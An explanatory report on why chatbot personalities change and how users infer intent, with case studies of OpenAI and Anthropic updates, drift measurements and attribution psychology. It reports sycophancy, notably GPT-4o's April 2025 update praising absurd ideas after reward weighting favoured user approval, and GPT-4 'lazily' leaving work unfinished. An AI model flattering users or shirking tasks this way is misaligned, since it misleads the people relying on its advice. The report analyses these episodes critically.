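# How Users Read Intent into Changes in an AI Model's Personality, and What Follows

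## How a model's personality changes, and what it means to call a change intended

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Regular users come to know how warm or blunt its replies are, whether it jokes and how readily it agrees. Here, "personality" means this stable manner and doesn't imply that the model has an inner life. A "personality change" is a shift in that manner that users notice, or believe they notice, whatever its cause.

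AI models' personalities change often. In November 2025 OpenAI released a version of its everyday model that it called "warmer" (*GPT‑5.1*, 2025), and by the end of May 2026 it had announced at least five more adjustments to tone or style (*Model Release Notes*). Many users who notice a change attribute intent to it, meaning they conclude that someone made it on purpose. They are sometimes right, and whether they are right in a given case depends on where a model's manner comes from and what can alter it.

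### Why a model can be said to have a personality

Companies make an assistant in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next words of an enormous number of documents. Predicting the dialogue in a novel, or the next post in a forum quarrel, requires some model of what the people involved want, what they believe and how they talk. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls the characters that a model learns to simulate this way "personas". A pre-trained model can already serve as a crude assistant by continuing the Assistant's lines in a dialogue between a "User" and an "Assistant".

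The second stage, post-training, shapes those lines. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic and credit the idea to many earlier writers, argue that post-training refines this one character without turning it into a different kind of thing. On their account, a user deals with the Assistant roughly as a reader deals with a character in a story. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose goals and temperament people can sensibly discuss although he isn't real.

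Some of the evidence comes from inside the models, where researchers have found patterns of activity that go with particular traits, such as sarcasm and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or sound advice). A trait's pattern is strong when a model processes text in which people display that trait. If researchers inject the pattern while the Assistant is answering, the Assistant displays the trait too. Marks and colleagues also cite work in which training data, a system prompt and examples within a conversation could each strengthen or weaken such a trait. This makes a change harder to explain from the outside, because several quite different interventions can change a reply in the same way.

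Pillay (2026) reports in *Why AI Systems Can't Help Developing Personalities* that Murray Shanahan, a professor of AI at Imperial College London, accepts the basic framework but worries that it is too centred on humans, since models can also play mythical and non-human roles. Pillay also stresses that companies can set limits on a character but cannot prescribe its behaviour in every situation.

Anthropomorphism means ascribing human traits, feelings or purposes to something that is not human. Marks and colleagues consider it risky to anthropomorphize the underlying network but reasonable to anthropomorphize the Assistant character, because thinking about the character's psychology helps predict its next reply. It helps much less in explaining why the character changed. When the hero of a novel turns cold, a reader can look for the hero's reasons or the author's. A chatbot's user can similarly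 look for the character's reasons or those of the company, which has several ways to change the character.

### The parts of a chat product that shape tone

The biggest change is a switch to a new model. The best-known example is OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but the model can also change within an existing conversation. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing chats continued automatically on newer ones, so a user could reopen a chat from the week before and get replies from a different model. Users also don't all get the same model at the same time. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, paying users moved to one version of GPT-6 in October 2026 and free users to another. Reaching a usage limit can also move someone to a smaller model.

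A model can change while keeping its name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness, and each involved new post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The company first trains the model on good example answers. The model then writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and their relative weights determine much of the model's manner. For instance, a signal built on users' thumbs-up ratings can favour agreeable answers. Companies also train for character directly. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic began doing so with its Claude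 3 models, aiming at traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness.

A company can change a model's personality much more quickly by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model before the user's first message. This requires no training. OpenAI did this in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default. ChatGPT users can also choose a base style and adjust the model's warmth or use of emoji.

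Tone can also change because of a router, software that decides which of several models answers a given message. In autumn 2025 OpenAI was using one to send parts of conversations that showed signs of acute distress to particular models, so the tone could shift mid-conversation because of something the user had just typed. OpenAI evidently regards such differences in tone as a defect, since in August 2026 it said that it had brought the tone of ChatGPT's quick and slower modes closer together.

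Safety filters and other layers also sit around the model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much these layers matter. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns, in which another AI model played a user with conspiratorial or manic ideas. They tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in the ordinary chat window and through the API, the direct connection that software developers use. ChatGPT-4o referred the simulated user to outside help 40 times as often in the chat window as through the API. Its rate of flattery, escalation and similar behaviour was nearly twice as high through the API. With 14 conversations per condition, the exact ratios deserve little weight. The researchers also had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the underlying models were the same, and they could not tell which layer caused the difference.

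The remaining influences arise in the user's own chats. Memory carries information from earlier chats into new ones. OpenAI has seen this make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has seen no evidence that it does so broadly. Long conversations can also change how a model behaves. Emotional exchanges can draw it away from its default Assistant character, and so can requests to speak in a particular voice. Finally, a model's word choice is partly random, so the same question can get a friendly answer one time and a flat one the next.

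### Four kinds of cause

Suppose a woman talks to the same chatbot most evenings. On Monday its replies are three chatty paragraphs long, use her name, and end with a question about her day. On Tuesday she gets two polite sentences, though she hasn't changed any settings.

The company may have wanted this change. Perhaps its staff read complaints that the chatbot gushed and rewrote the system prompt to make it brief and reserved. Real companies make such changes openly. In February 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant to sound "more measured and grounded in tone", less than three weeks after making the same model more conversational.

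The coolness could also be a side effect, meaning that the training did what its designers set it up to do but also changed something they didn't mean to change. Suppose the company had trained the model to make fewer factual errors, and the answers that scored best happened to be short and dry. The model could then become cooler in her evening chats without anyone having considered them. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o markedly more flattering is an example of a side effect, since OpenAI intended the update but not the flattery.

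Training a model for one personality can also change how it writes outside that personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how, over several models, goblins and gremlins became more common in the models' metaphors. ChatGPT offered an optional "Nerdy" personality at the time, and the reward signal used to train it had scored answers that mentioned such creatures higher than answers that didn't. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The habit also grew in training samples that did not use the Nerdy instructions, probably because later training reused text the model had written. OpenAI had intended to give a playful style to users who chose it. The spread of goblins to other users was unintended, and OpenAI took months to find the cause.

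A third possibility is a fault, meaning that some part of the system fails to do what its designers built it to do, which is not the case with a side effect. An error might stop the chatbot from loading its notes about the woman, so that it no longer uses her name or asks about her day. In August and early September 2025, users of Claude reported degraded or inconsistent answers, which Anthropic traced to three separate bugs in its infrastructure (InfoQ, 2025). Like most faults that companies have documented, these bugs damaged the quality of answers more than their warmth, but a user who gets a careless reply may well take it as indifference.

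It is also possible that nothing changed. A user might write at length about a quarrel with her sister on Monday, then open a new chat on Tuesday and ask how long to boil an egg. The two replies would differ because her messages did, even though the company's product was the same on both days.

Most of the evidence about causes comes from the companies' own accounts, usually written after complaints. Outside checks are rare, and they tend to detect a change without identifying its cause. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 through the API with the August results of SpiralBench, an earlier benchmark by their co-author Sam Paech. The August results showed about ten times more bad behaviour than good, and the October results showed the reverse. ChatGPT-4o's results on the same prompts changed little, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the reversal.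 On 3 October, OpenAI had announced new training for conversations about distress, which may account for some of the reversal.

Real episodes also mix the kinds. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* goes through one from spring 2026 that affected its programming tool:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten long waits. It wanted this change, and its tests had already shown a slight loss of intelligence.
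- On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning, so that Claude seemed "forgetful and repetitive".
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter replies. Brevity was the aim; the side effect was poorer coding, with a 3% drop on one evaluation.

The changes reached different groups of users at different times. Together they looked like a broad but uneven decline, and at first Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

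The March reduction is also hard to classify. Anthropic did not want a less capable tool, but it foresaw a small loss and accepted it in exchange for speed. Some people would call the loss intended, and others would call it a side effect. The ordinary meaning of "intended" allows both readings, so two users can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the company meant it.

### Cause, intent, motive and blame

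Users who say "they made it cold on purpose" are usually combining several judgements. The judgement about cause is about who or what produced the change, and the judgement about intent is about whether anyone meant to produce it. The inferred motive is the reason a user supposes someone had for an intended change, such as saving money or protecting users. Blame is a judgement about whether someone did wrong.

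A small episode from late 2026 illustrates the differences between cause, intent, motive and blame. In September, some ChatGPT users complained that the chatbot addressed them by name at the start of nearly every reply. After the release of GPT-6.2 in November, users complained of the opposite, and one reported six conversations in which the chatbot never used their name. Justin Bleuel of OpenAI explained that the company had asked an earlier model to use names less often and had "overcorrected", as Keverenge (2026) reports in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*. The cause was therefore an instruction from OpenAI, which intended names to become rarer but not to almost disappear. As far as the public record shows, the motive was to address the September complaints. On blame, OpenAI accepted that it had gone too far and began rolling out a fix. A user who had decided that OpenAI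 was trying to stop people from growing attached would have been right that the company caused the change, partly right about its intent and, on that record, wrong about its motive.

Users may accept a deliberate change and blame a company for an accidental one. The woman in the example might learn that the company deliberately made its chatbot less warm, to protect people who were becoming dependent on it, and think this decent. Or she might learn that the change was an accident and be angry that nobody had tested for it. Anthropic also distinguished intent from responsibility in the 2026 account. It denied ever degrading its models intentionally, but accepted that its own changes had caused the trouble and called the March reduction "the wrong tradeoff".

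The discussion so far has assumed that any intent behind a change is the company's. Some users suspect the model instead, and whether a model can have intentions of its own is in dispute. Marks and colleagues set out a range of positions. At one end, the underlying network has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the network is a neutral engine, comparable to an operating system, and any goals belong to the character it simulates. In between, training might produce a simple mechanism that picks whichever character serves some goal, such as keeping users engaged, although no single character has that goal. They do not think the evidence so far settles which view is correct, and they note that "agency" has no well-established definition. Users' beliefs matter here whichever view is correct, because someone who thinks a chatbot has grown bored of them may stop confiding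 in it.

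## How users notice a change, and how often they explain it correctly

Users can be right that a chatbot's replies have changed and wrong about why. Companies have published explanations for a handful of episodes, and these can be compared with what users believed. The comparison can't establish how often users explain changes correctly overall, because companies choose which episodes to explain and have an interest in what the explanations say. Most of the evidence comes from people using chatbots that had changed. The main exception is a large study of votes on models that hadn't.

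### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Over the weekend, users filled social media with examples of its absurd praise. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a screenshot in which a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet" and the chatbot replied that this was "incredibly powerful". The blogger Tim Urban felt like Mark Twain after pasting in some chapters of a manuscript. The favorite example of Simon Willison (2025), a developer who blogs about AI, was a Reddit post whose author had proposed selling literal shit on a stick. ChatGPT had called the idea genius and recommended investing $30,000 in it.

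OpenAI hadn't announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle, so users noticed it from the replies alone, within about two days. They had been slower to notice the gradual change before it. According to *Personality and Persuasion*, a One Useful Thing newsletter post from the following days, GPT-4o had been growing steadily more flattering for some time, and the update brought the trend to wider attention.

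By Sunday OpenAI agreed that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explained that the company had wanted a more intuitive default personality and had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer account on 2 May explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

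A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose during training the model writes two replies to someone with a weak business plan. The candid reply names the plan's main flaw, and the flattering reply calls the plan inspired. One signal scores the quality of each reply from 0 to 1, and another scores how likely users are to approve of it. If *w* is the weight on approval, the total reward is (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval.

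| Reply | Quality | Approval | Reward at *w* = 0.2 | Reward at *w* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The candid reply scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3*w*, so the flattering reply scores higher when *w*, the weight on approval, exceeds one third. Training then makes flattering replies more common, even though nobody asked for flattery and whoever raised the weight may only have wanted the model to learn from dissatisfied users. Many tests would also miss the problem. On an arithmetic question, a correct answer might score 1 for quality and 0.8 for approval, while a wrong one might score 0 and 0.3. The correct answer then scores higher at every weight, so the model's maths results look as good as before.

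OpenAI's real checks failed in a similar way. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' reactions.

Outsiders offered at least two explanations at the time. Kelsey Piper, a writer at Vox, guessed that OpenAI had been testing personalities side by side, where the more flattering answer probably wins. Piper suggested that users then hated the flattery once it was everywhere, and compared this to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that did well in taste tests but sold badly. A user on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, thought it more likely that OpenAI had deliberately trained the model to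 flatter people so that they would trust it and keep talking.

Piper's guess came close to the account that OpenAI published a few days later. The company denied the forum user's version. According to One Useful Thing, OpenAI said it had overreacted to user feedback and had not tried to manipulate anyone's feelings. Later reporting complicates that denial. The Decoder, summarizing a New York Times investigation, reports that the share of users who came back each day or week had become a key measure of ChatGPT's success. A version labeled "HH" internally won the A/B tests because users returned to it more often, but the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it.

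This conflicts with OpenAI's account, in which hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and some testers worried more about tone and style. If the Times is right, OpenAI released a model that its own specialists had called sycophantic, because it scored better on a measure of engagement. That is still different from ordering staff to make the model flatter users, and the fast rollback suggests that OpenAI did not want this much flattery. But the forum user would have been right about the commercial pressure behind the change. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2025) also saw sycophancy as an industry-wide problem with no easy fix, so there is less need to explain it by a plan specific to OpenAI.

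### Complaints of secret degradation

Anyone could recognise the April flattery from a screenshot. Users have also complained for years that models have become less careful or less willing to work, but that is much harder to show.

In December 2023 many ChatGPT users reported that GPT-4 had become "lazy", for example by leaving code unfinished or telling them to do the rest themselves. OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November and had not intended any such effect, but it took the reports seriously. Some users guessed that the model had learned from human writing to slow down in December. In January 2024 OpenAI released a new version meant to reduce the laziness. The case supports the users' observation but not any particular explanation, because OpenAI never published a full diagnosis.

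Anthropic answered similar complaints in 2024 with flat denials. In April, its employee Jason Clinton wrote that the Claude 3 model was stored in a file that never changed, and that every server ran the same software with the same randomness setting (quoted in Willison, 2024). In August, the company said that it had changed neither the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model nor the system that runs it (statement reproduced in Willison, 2024). Neither statement mentions the Claude app's system prompt, so both could be true even if some users were getting different replies.

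The complaints of August and September 2025 had a better foundation. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident report, describes a bug that degraded some of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September and grew worse in the last week. Another bug affected Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Willison (2025) adds that Anthropic had already reported a problem with Opus 4 and 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours. The company thanked users for reports that had helped it isolate the bugs, and said it never intentionally degraded quality "as a result of demand or other factors". Users were right that quality had declined, but by Anthropic's account, those who suspected it of saving computing power were wrong about the cause. The first bug affected only a small percentage of Sonnet 4's requests, so some of the people complaining had probably never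 received an affected answer.

Users could also become suspicious before any decline. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), a study of Reddit posts, paraphrases a user who, when Claude Opus 4.1 was released, urged others to take screenshots at once so that they would have proof when Anthropic quietly made it worse a few weeks later. A bug did follow within weeks. Someone who had taken that advice would have had good evidence of a decline, and might easily have taken it as evidence that Anthropic had planned the decline. Another user found the company's denial more worrying than the bug, and maintained that the problem had continued after Anthropic declared it fixed.

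The spring 2026 episode with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is the most instructive because it combined an intended reduction in reasoning with a bug and a side effect. Anthropic had explained the lower reasoning setting in a message inside the product, and users could switch back, though most kept the default. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated experiment hid it in most of the company's own sessions, so Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. Anthropic thinks the same bug also explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast, because the tool had to reprocess text that it would normally have stored.

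At least one outsider, Stella Laurenzo, measured the change by analysing 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which the model reads a file or runs a command. InfoQ (2026) reports that Laurenzo found Claude had shifted from researching before acting towards editing straight away, with shallower reasoning. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms the two describe match closely. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and that the models themselves were not to blame.

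In both Anthropic episodes, users were better at noticing a decline than at identifying its source. But in both, the company investigated and found a problem. Companies rarely publish post-mortems on complaints that turned up no problem, so the published cases may make users look more perceptive than they are on average.

### What tests of drift have found

Researchers can check for changes without relying on users or companies by putting the same questions to a model at different times. The best-known attempt is a 2023 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first version of the study reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and that the share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that ChatGPT was getting worse.

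Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the results showed a change in behaviour and not necessarily a loss of ability. All the numbers in the prime test were prime, so a model that had switched from usually answering "yes" to usually answering "no" would appear to have collapsed even if it had never been able to do the task. The code had failed largely because the June version wrapped it in formatting marks, and the study had not checked whether the code was otherwise correct. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers to the test and found a smaller drop, from 84% to 51%. Their work still shows that a model's behaviour, including its willingness to answer sensitive questions, can change a good deal in three months. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that the two versions were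 explicitly different, so the work doesn't show a secret change.

A test of drift also has to allow for a model's ordinary inconsistency. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured how often a version gave a different answer when asked the same question again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. It also reviews newer work, including the repeated test of ChatGPT-5 by Kirgis and colleagues and a study that traced changes in moral values across editions of 14 models. None of the studies it reviews reports how small a change its method could have detected, so a finding of "no change" from one of them is hard to interpret.

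Chauvin and colleagues detect changes in a model using the probabilities it assigns to each candidate before writing a word or part of one. Their method repeatedly sends the single letter "x", averages the probabilities of the most likely first candidates, and measures how far these averages have moved since an earlier period. In laboratory trials, it could detect a single step of additional training, a change too small for any user to notice. Hourly monitoring costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

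The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses developers use to reach a model, at ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were at OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and which one might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not answer. Undisclosed changes do happen, then, but the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also covers only developers' connections, whereas most users reach a model through an app with its own system prompt and router.

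### When the users change

An unchanged model can also seem to get worse because its users have become harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and get answers from two anonymous models. Visitors can vote for one of the answers, for a tie, or that both are bad. The study used only votes on pairs of models whose versions were fixed.

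For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. It rose in all fourteen pairs that received at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, going from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Voters had become less willing to accept either answer. They hadn't become careless, since those who chose a winner in 2024 picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

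A change in who was voting cannot account for all of this. The same voters became harsher over time, by 1.90 points a month, and people who first voted in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than people who had started in 2023. Controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts made little difference, and changes to the website did not explain the trend. The most likely explanation is that people judge each answer against the AI they are used to, and AI in general was improving fast. Voters were not harsher just after seeing stronger models, which suggests that their standard changes slowly.

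The data contain no prompt text, so people may have been asking harder questions in ways the controls missed. The researchers identified "the same voter" by network address, which several people can share, and the votes concern whole answers rather than tone. Still, the votes cover the months in which Anthropic was denying any change to Claude. On pairs of dated OpenAI and Anthropic models, dissatisfaction rose by 1.41 points a month. Clinton and the people complaining could both have described their side accurately.

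A drift of this size can explain complaints that build up slowly, but not an outcry over a single weekend like the one in April 2025. The speed at which complaints appear is therefore a clue to their cause.

### Reactions to 35 model releases

In their Reddit study, Rahimzadeh and colleagues looked more broadly at how people react when a model changes openly. They collected 668,063 posts from 20 forums about AI products, dated October 2022 to December 2025. A language model identified which AI models each post mentioned, whether its author was positive or negative about them, and which of 236 themes it touched on. Its sentiment labels agreed well with the human majority on 150 posts that people had also labelled. For each of 35 releases, the researchers compared posts from before and after the release date, using 46 days on each side for OpenAI and 55 for Anthropic.

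Seventeen releases coincided with a statistically significant shift in sentiment, and the providers differed considerably:

| Provider | Long-term trend in negative posts | Notable releases (change in negative posts, percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up from 27% to 46%, late 2022 to late 2025 | GPT-5: +10.3; GPT-5.1: −4.3 |
| Anthropic | Down from 49% to 27%, late 2023 to late 2025 | Claude 4: −10.5; Claude 4.1: +6.4 |
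| Google | Up by about 15 points, early 2023 to late 2025 | Gemini 2.5: +0.1 |
| DeepSeek | No clear trend | R1: +16.0 |

Rising standards may have contributed to the trends for OpenAI and Google, but they can't fully explain them, because Anthropic's trend moved in the opposite direction. Individual shifts also had different causes. Claude 4 launched alongside the general release of Claude Code, which many programmers liked. DeepSeek's R1 drew so many new users that its service kept failing, and much of the anger was about error messages.

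The share of posts saying that performance had declined rose by 9.3 points after GPT-5, by 6.8 after Claude 4.1 and by 5.6 after Gemini 2.5. OpenAI had openly replaced its model. Claude 4.1 had a confirmed bug, and new weekly usage limits were annoying people in the same weeks. Google had released a new version of Gemini 2.5 on 6 May, and users named that version in their complaints. However, the 104-day comparison period for Gemini also included several other product changes. Large groups of users do seem to react to real events, but they describe quite different events in nearly the same words, so a post saying that a model "got worse" is weak evidence about what happened to it.

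The study can't show that a release caused a shift. It also notes that Reddit users are probably more technical than most, that some posts may be AI-written, and that the same people post repeatedly and in bursts. A hundred similar complaints in one week are therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred independent observations.

### How likely is a deliberate change?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a user can infer from the impression that replies have become worse. All the numbers here are invented. Imagine 1,000 months of chatbot use, each by a different person at a different time. "Deliberate" means the company wanted the effect the user dislikes, such as shorter or cooler replies.

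| What happened that month | Months | Months in which replies seemed worse |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate change | 40 | 20 |
| Side effect of an update | 60 | 30 |
| Fault | 50 | 25 |
| No change | 850 | 102 |
| Total | 1,000 | 177 |

Users notice half of the real changes of each kind. When nothing has changed, 8% of users have a run of poor replies by chance, which gives 68 false impressions. Another 4% have read complaints online and start to see flaws that were always there, which adds 34 more. When replies seem worse to a user, the probability of a deliberate change is (0.5 × 0.04) / 0.177, or about 11%, and the probability of any change is 75 in 177, or 42%.

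Now suppose the user reruns some saved prompts, and this test detects 90% of real changes and gives a false alarm in 5% of the months without one. A positive result raises the probability of a real change to 93%, but the probability of a deliberate change to only 25%. Even a perfect test could not raise the probability of a deliberate change above 27%, because only 20 of the 75 real changes that users noticed are deliberate, and the test detects changes equally well whatever their cause. To tell the causes apart, a user needs evidence that is more likely under one than another, such as a release note announcing a more reserved tone.

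A company's denial is weak evidence of this kind, because a company that had degraded its model on purpose would also have good reason to deny it. If such a company would issue a denial 80% of the time and an innocent one always would, a denial lowers the original 11% only to about 9%. Post-mortems like Anthropic's deserve more weight because they give dates and mechanisms that outsiders can check against their own records, as the comparison with Laurenzo's audit shows.

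The answer also depends heavily on the user's starting assumptions. A user might believe that companies deliberately worsen their chatbots in 200 months out of 1,000, with the extra months taken from those without any change. After the same disappointing replies, that user should put the probability of deliberate worsening at 42%. Two people can therefore reason correctly from identical conversations and disagree about whether the company made the chatbot worse on purpose.

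## Why an unexpected change is read as deliberate

Several findings from psychological research since the 1940s suggest that people lean towards calling an unexpected change deliberate, especially when they dislike it. When a chatbot turns curt, few users work out probabilities instead. The classic experiments used moving shapes, gambling games, gadgets and invented company chairmen. Newer studies measure how much mind people see in language models, but mostly in models that stay the same. Researchers don't appear to have changed a chatbot's personality without warning and then asked its users whether the change was deliberate. Applying this work to changed chatbots is extrapolation, apart from a couple of studies that come close.

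### Looking for a cause

Attribution theory, the study of how people explain behaviour, began with the Austrian psychologist Fritz Heider. In 1944 Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of moving shapes. All but one of the participants described a human drama in which the shapes had motives and feelings, as Waytz (2013) recounts in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*. Attributing motives to the shapes let viewers follow the film as a story. Heider later wrote that, seen only as movement, it was "a chaos of juxtaposed items".

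Heider also distinguished intended results from those that merely happen. One sign of intention is that different paths lead to the same result. An attacker, for example, will follow a person who steps aside, while a falling rock will not. The woman whose evening chatbot went from three chatty paragraphs to two polite sentences asks for more detail, mentions her day and starts a new chat, and each time she gets two polite sentences. This makes the chatbot seem determined to be brief, but a fault that kept it from loading its notes about her might produce the same replies.

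In the late 1960s, Harold Kelley proposed that people find causes much as a statistician would, by checking what varies with an effect. Under his covariation model, a user of the curt chatbot would ask whether other users get curt replies too, whether only this chatbot gives them, and whether they persist.

| Do other users see it? | Only with this chatbot? | Does it persist? | Where the cause probably lies |
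|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | In the product |
| No | No | Yes | In the user, for example in how she writes or what she expects |
| No | Yes | Yes | In her account, for example its memory or an update that has reached only some people |
| Either | Either | No | In passing circumstances, for example chance or an unusually long chat |

Users can use the answers to locate a cause, but not to tell whether anyone intended the effect. A bug that affects every user and a new instruction to be brief both belong in the top row. Users also get poor answers to the questions. Someone who asks a forum whether others have noticed the curtness will hear mostly from people who have, and because a model's replies vary randomly, it is hard to tell after two evenings whether the change persists.

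Kelley added that people give less weight to one possible cause when they know of another that would be enough to explain the effect. This "discounting" depends on knowing the alternatives, so a user who has never heard of routers or staged rollouts has little reason to doubt that somebody decided to make the chatbot curt.

People apply some of this reasoning to objects too. In *The Brooms in Fantasia*, Harris and Fiske (2008) found that participants attributed dispositions to whole categories of objects under much the same conditions as people attribute dispositions to one another. A user who sees the same curtness everywhere may similarly conclude that the model is cold. That is a belief about the model's character, and the user can hold it without believing that the model or anyone else chose the coldness.

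### Bad outcomes and outside agents

In *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009), Carey Morewedge tested whether people see an agent behind bad outcomes more readily than behind good ones. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can accept the division or leave both with nothing. They judged whether their partner was a human or a computer, and chose "human" more often after unusually stingy offers than after unusually generous ones. The result held even when the human partner had no money at stake, which counts against the explanation that people simply expect humans to be greedier than computers.

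Other experiments used gambles in which participants knew that winning and losing were equally likely. They were most inclined to suspect an impartial person of influencing the result when they lost. A loss was no better evidence of interference than a win, so the difference came from how people felt about the outcome. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *When Bad Things Happen*, the difference appeared whether or not participants had expected to win, which makes surprise an unlikely explanation. Morewedge's everyday example was people whose computer seems "out to get them" when it deletes an important file, though people rarely suspect it of anything when they find the file.

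The tendency may start in infancy. Hamlin and Baron report in *Agency Attribution in Infancy* that six-month-olds attributed agency to a mechanical claw that caused a bad outcome, but not to one that caused a good outcome.

If the bias extends to chatbots, more people will think an update was deliberate when it makes replies colder than when it makes them warmer, even if both updates are accidental. But Morewedge's gamblers were choosing between a person and chance. A chatbot's user already knows that a company built the product and keeps changing it, so she has to decide whether the company intended this particular effect. The gambling experiments did not test that.

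### What people count as doing something on purpose

In 1997 Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe investigated what ordinary people mean by "intentionally". In their first study, people rated how intentional various behaviours were. The raters agreed closely whether or not they were given a definition, so they evidently already shared a concept. Chandrashekar, in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, reports two replications, with 46 and 817 participants, that supported both results.

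When Malle and Knobe asked people to define the word, the answers contained four conditions, and people's judgements of actual cases revealed a fifth, skill. For a company whose chatbot has turned cold, the conditions would be:

- **Desire:** the company wanted cooler replies.
- **Belief:** it expected the update to produce them.
- **Intention:** it decided to make the update for that purpose.
- **Awareness:** it knew what it was doing while it did it.
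- **Skill:** it was able to produce cooler replies reliably, so that the result was no fluke.

By this standard, and by OpenAI's account, the company did not intentionally make GPT-4o so flattering in April 2025, because it neither wanted nor expected that much flattery. Users can't observe any of the five conditions directly, so they have to guess at them from the result. They may be especially quick to assume skill, since a company that built the model might seem able to set its warmth precisely. The spread of goblins through OpenAI's models suggests much looser control. Users who overestimate that control will find it hard to believe that a change was accidental.

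These conditions describe how people use a concept. Malle and Knobe (2001) explicitly set aside the philosophers' question of what desires and intentions really are. This approach suits predicting complaints, because complaints depend on what users mean by "on purpose".

### The chairman and the environment

Six years after his work with Malle, Knobe concluded that it had missed something about side effects. A company, for example, often knows that a plan will have an effect it doesn't want, and goes ahead anyway. Philosophers disagreed about whether anyone brings about such an effect intentionally. Alfred Mele's analysis at the time implied that nobody does, while Michael Bratman's allowed that people sometimes do. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) put the question to 78 people in a Manhattan park.

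Each participant read one of two stories in which a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits. In one story it will also harm the environment, and in the other it will help the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming (or helping) the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it has the predicted effect. Participants then said whether the chairman had intentionally harmed (or helped) the environment.

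Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people and a military story to check whether the first result depended on people's ideas about corporations. In the story, a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill sends soldiers there, knowing the order will move them into the enemy's line of fire in one version and out of it in the other.

| Story | Side effect | Participants who called it intentional |
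|---|---|---|
| Chairman | Harms the environment | 82% |
| Chairman | Helps the environment | 23% |
| Lieutenant | Puts soldiers in the line of fire | 77% |
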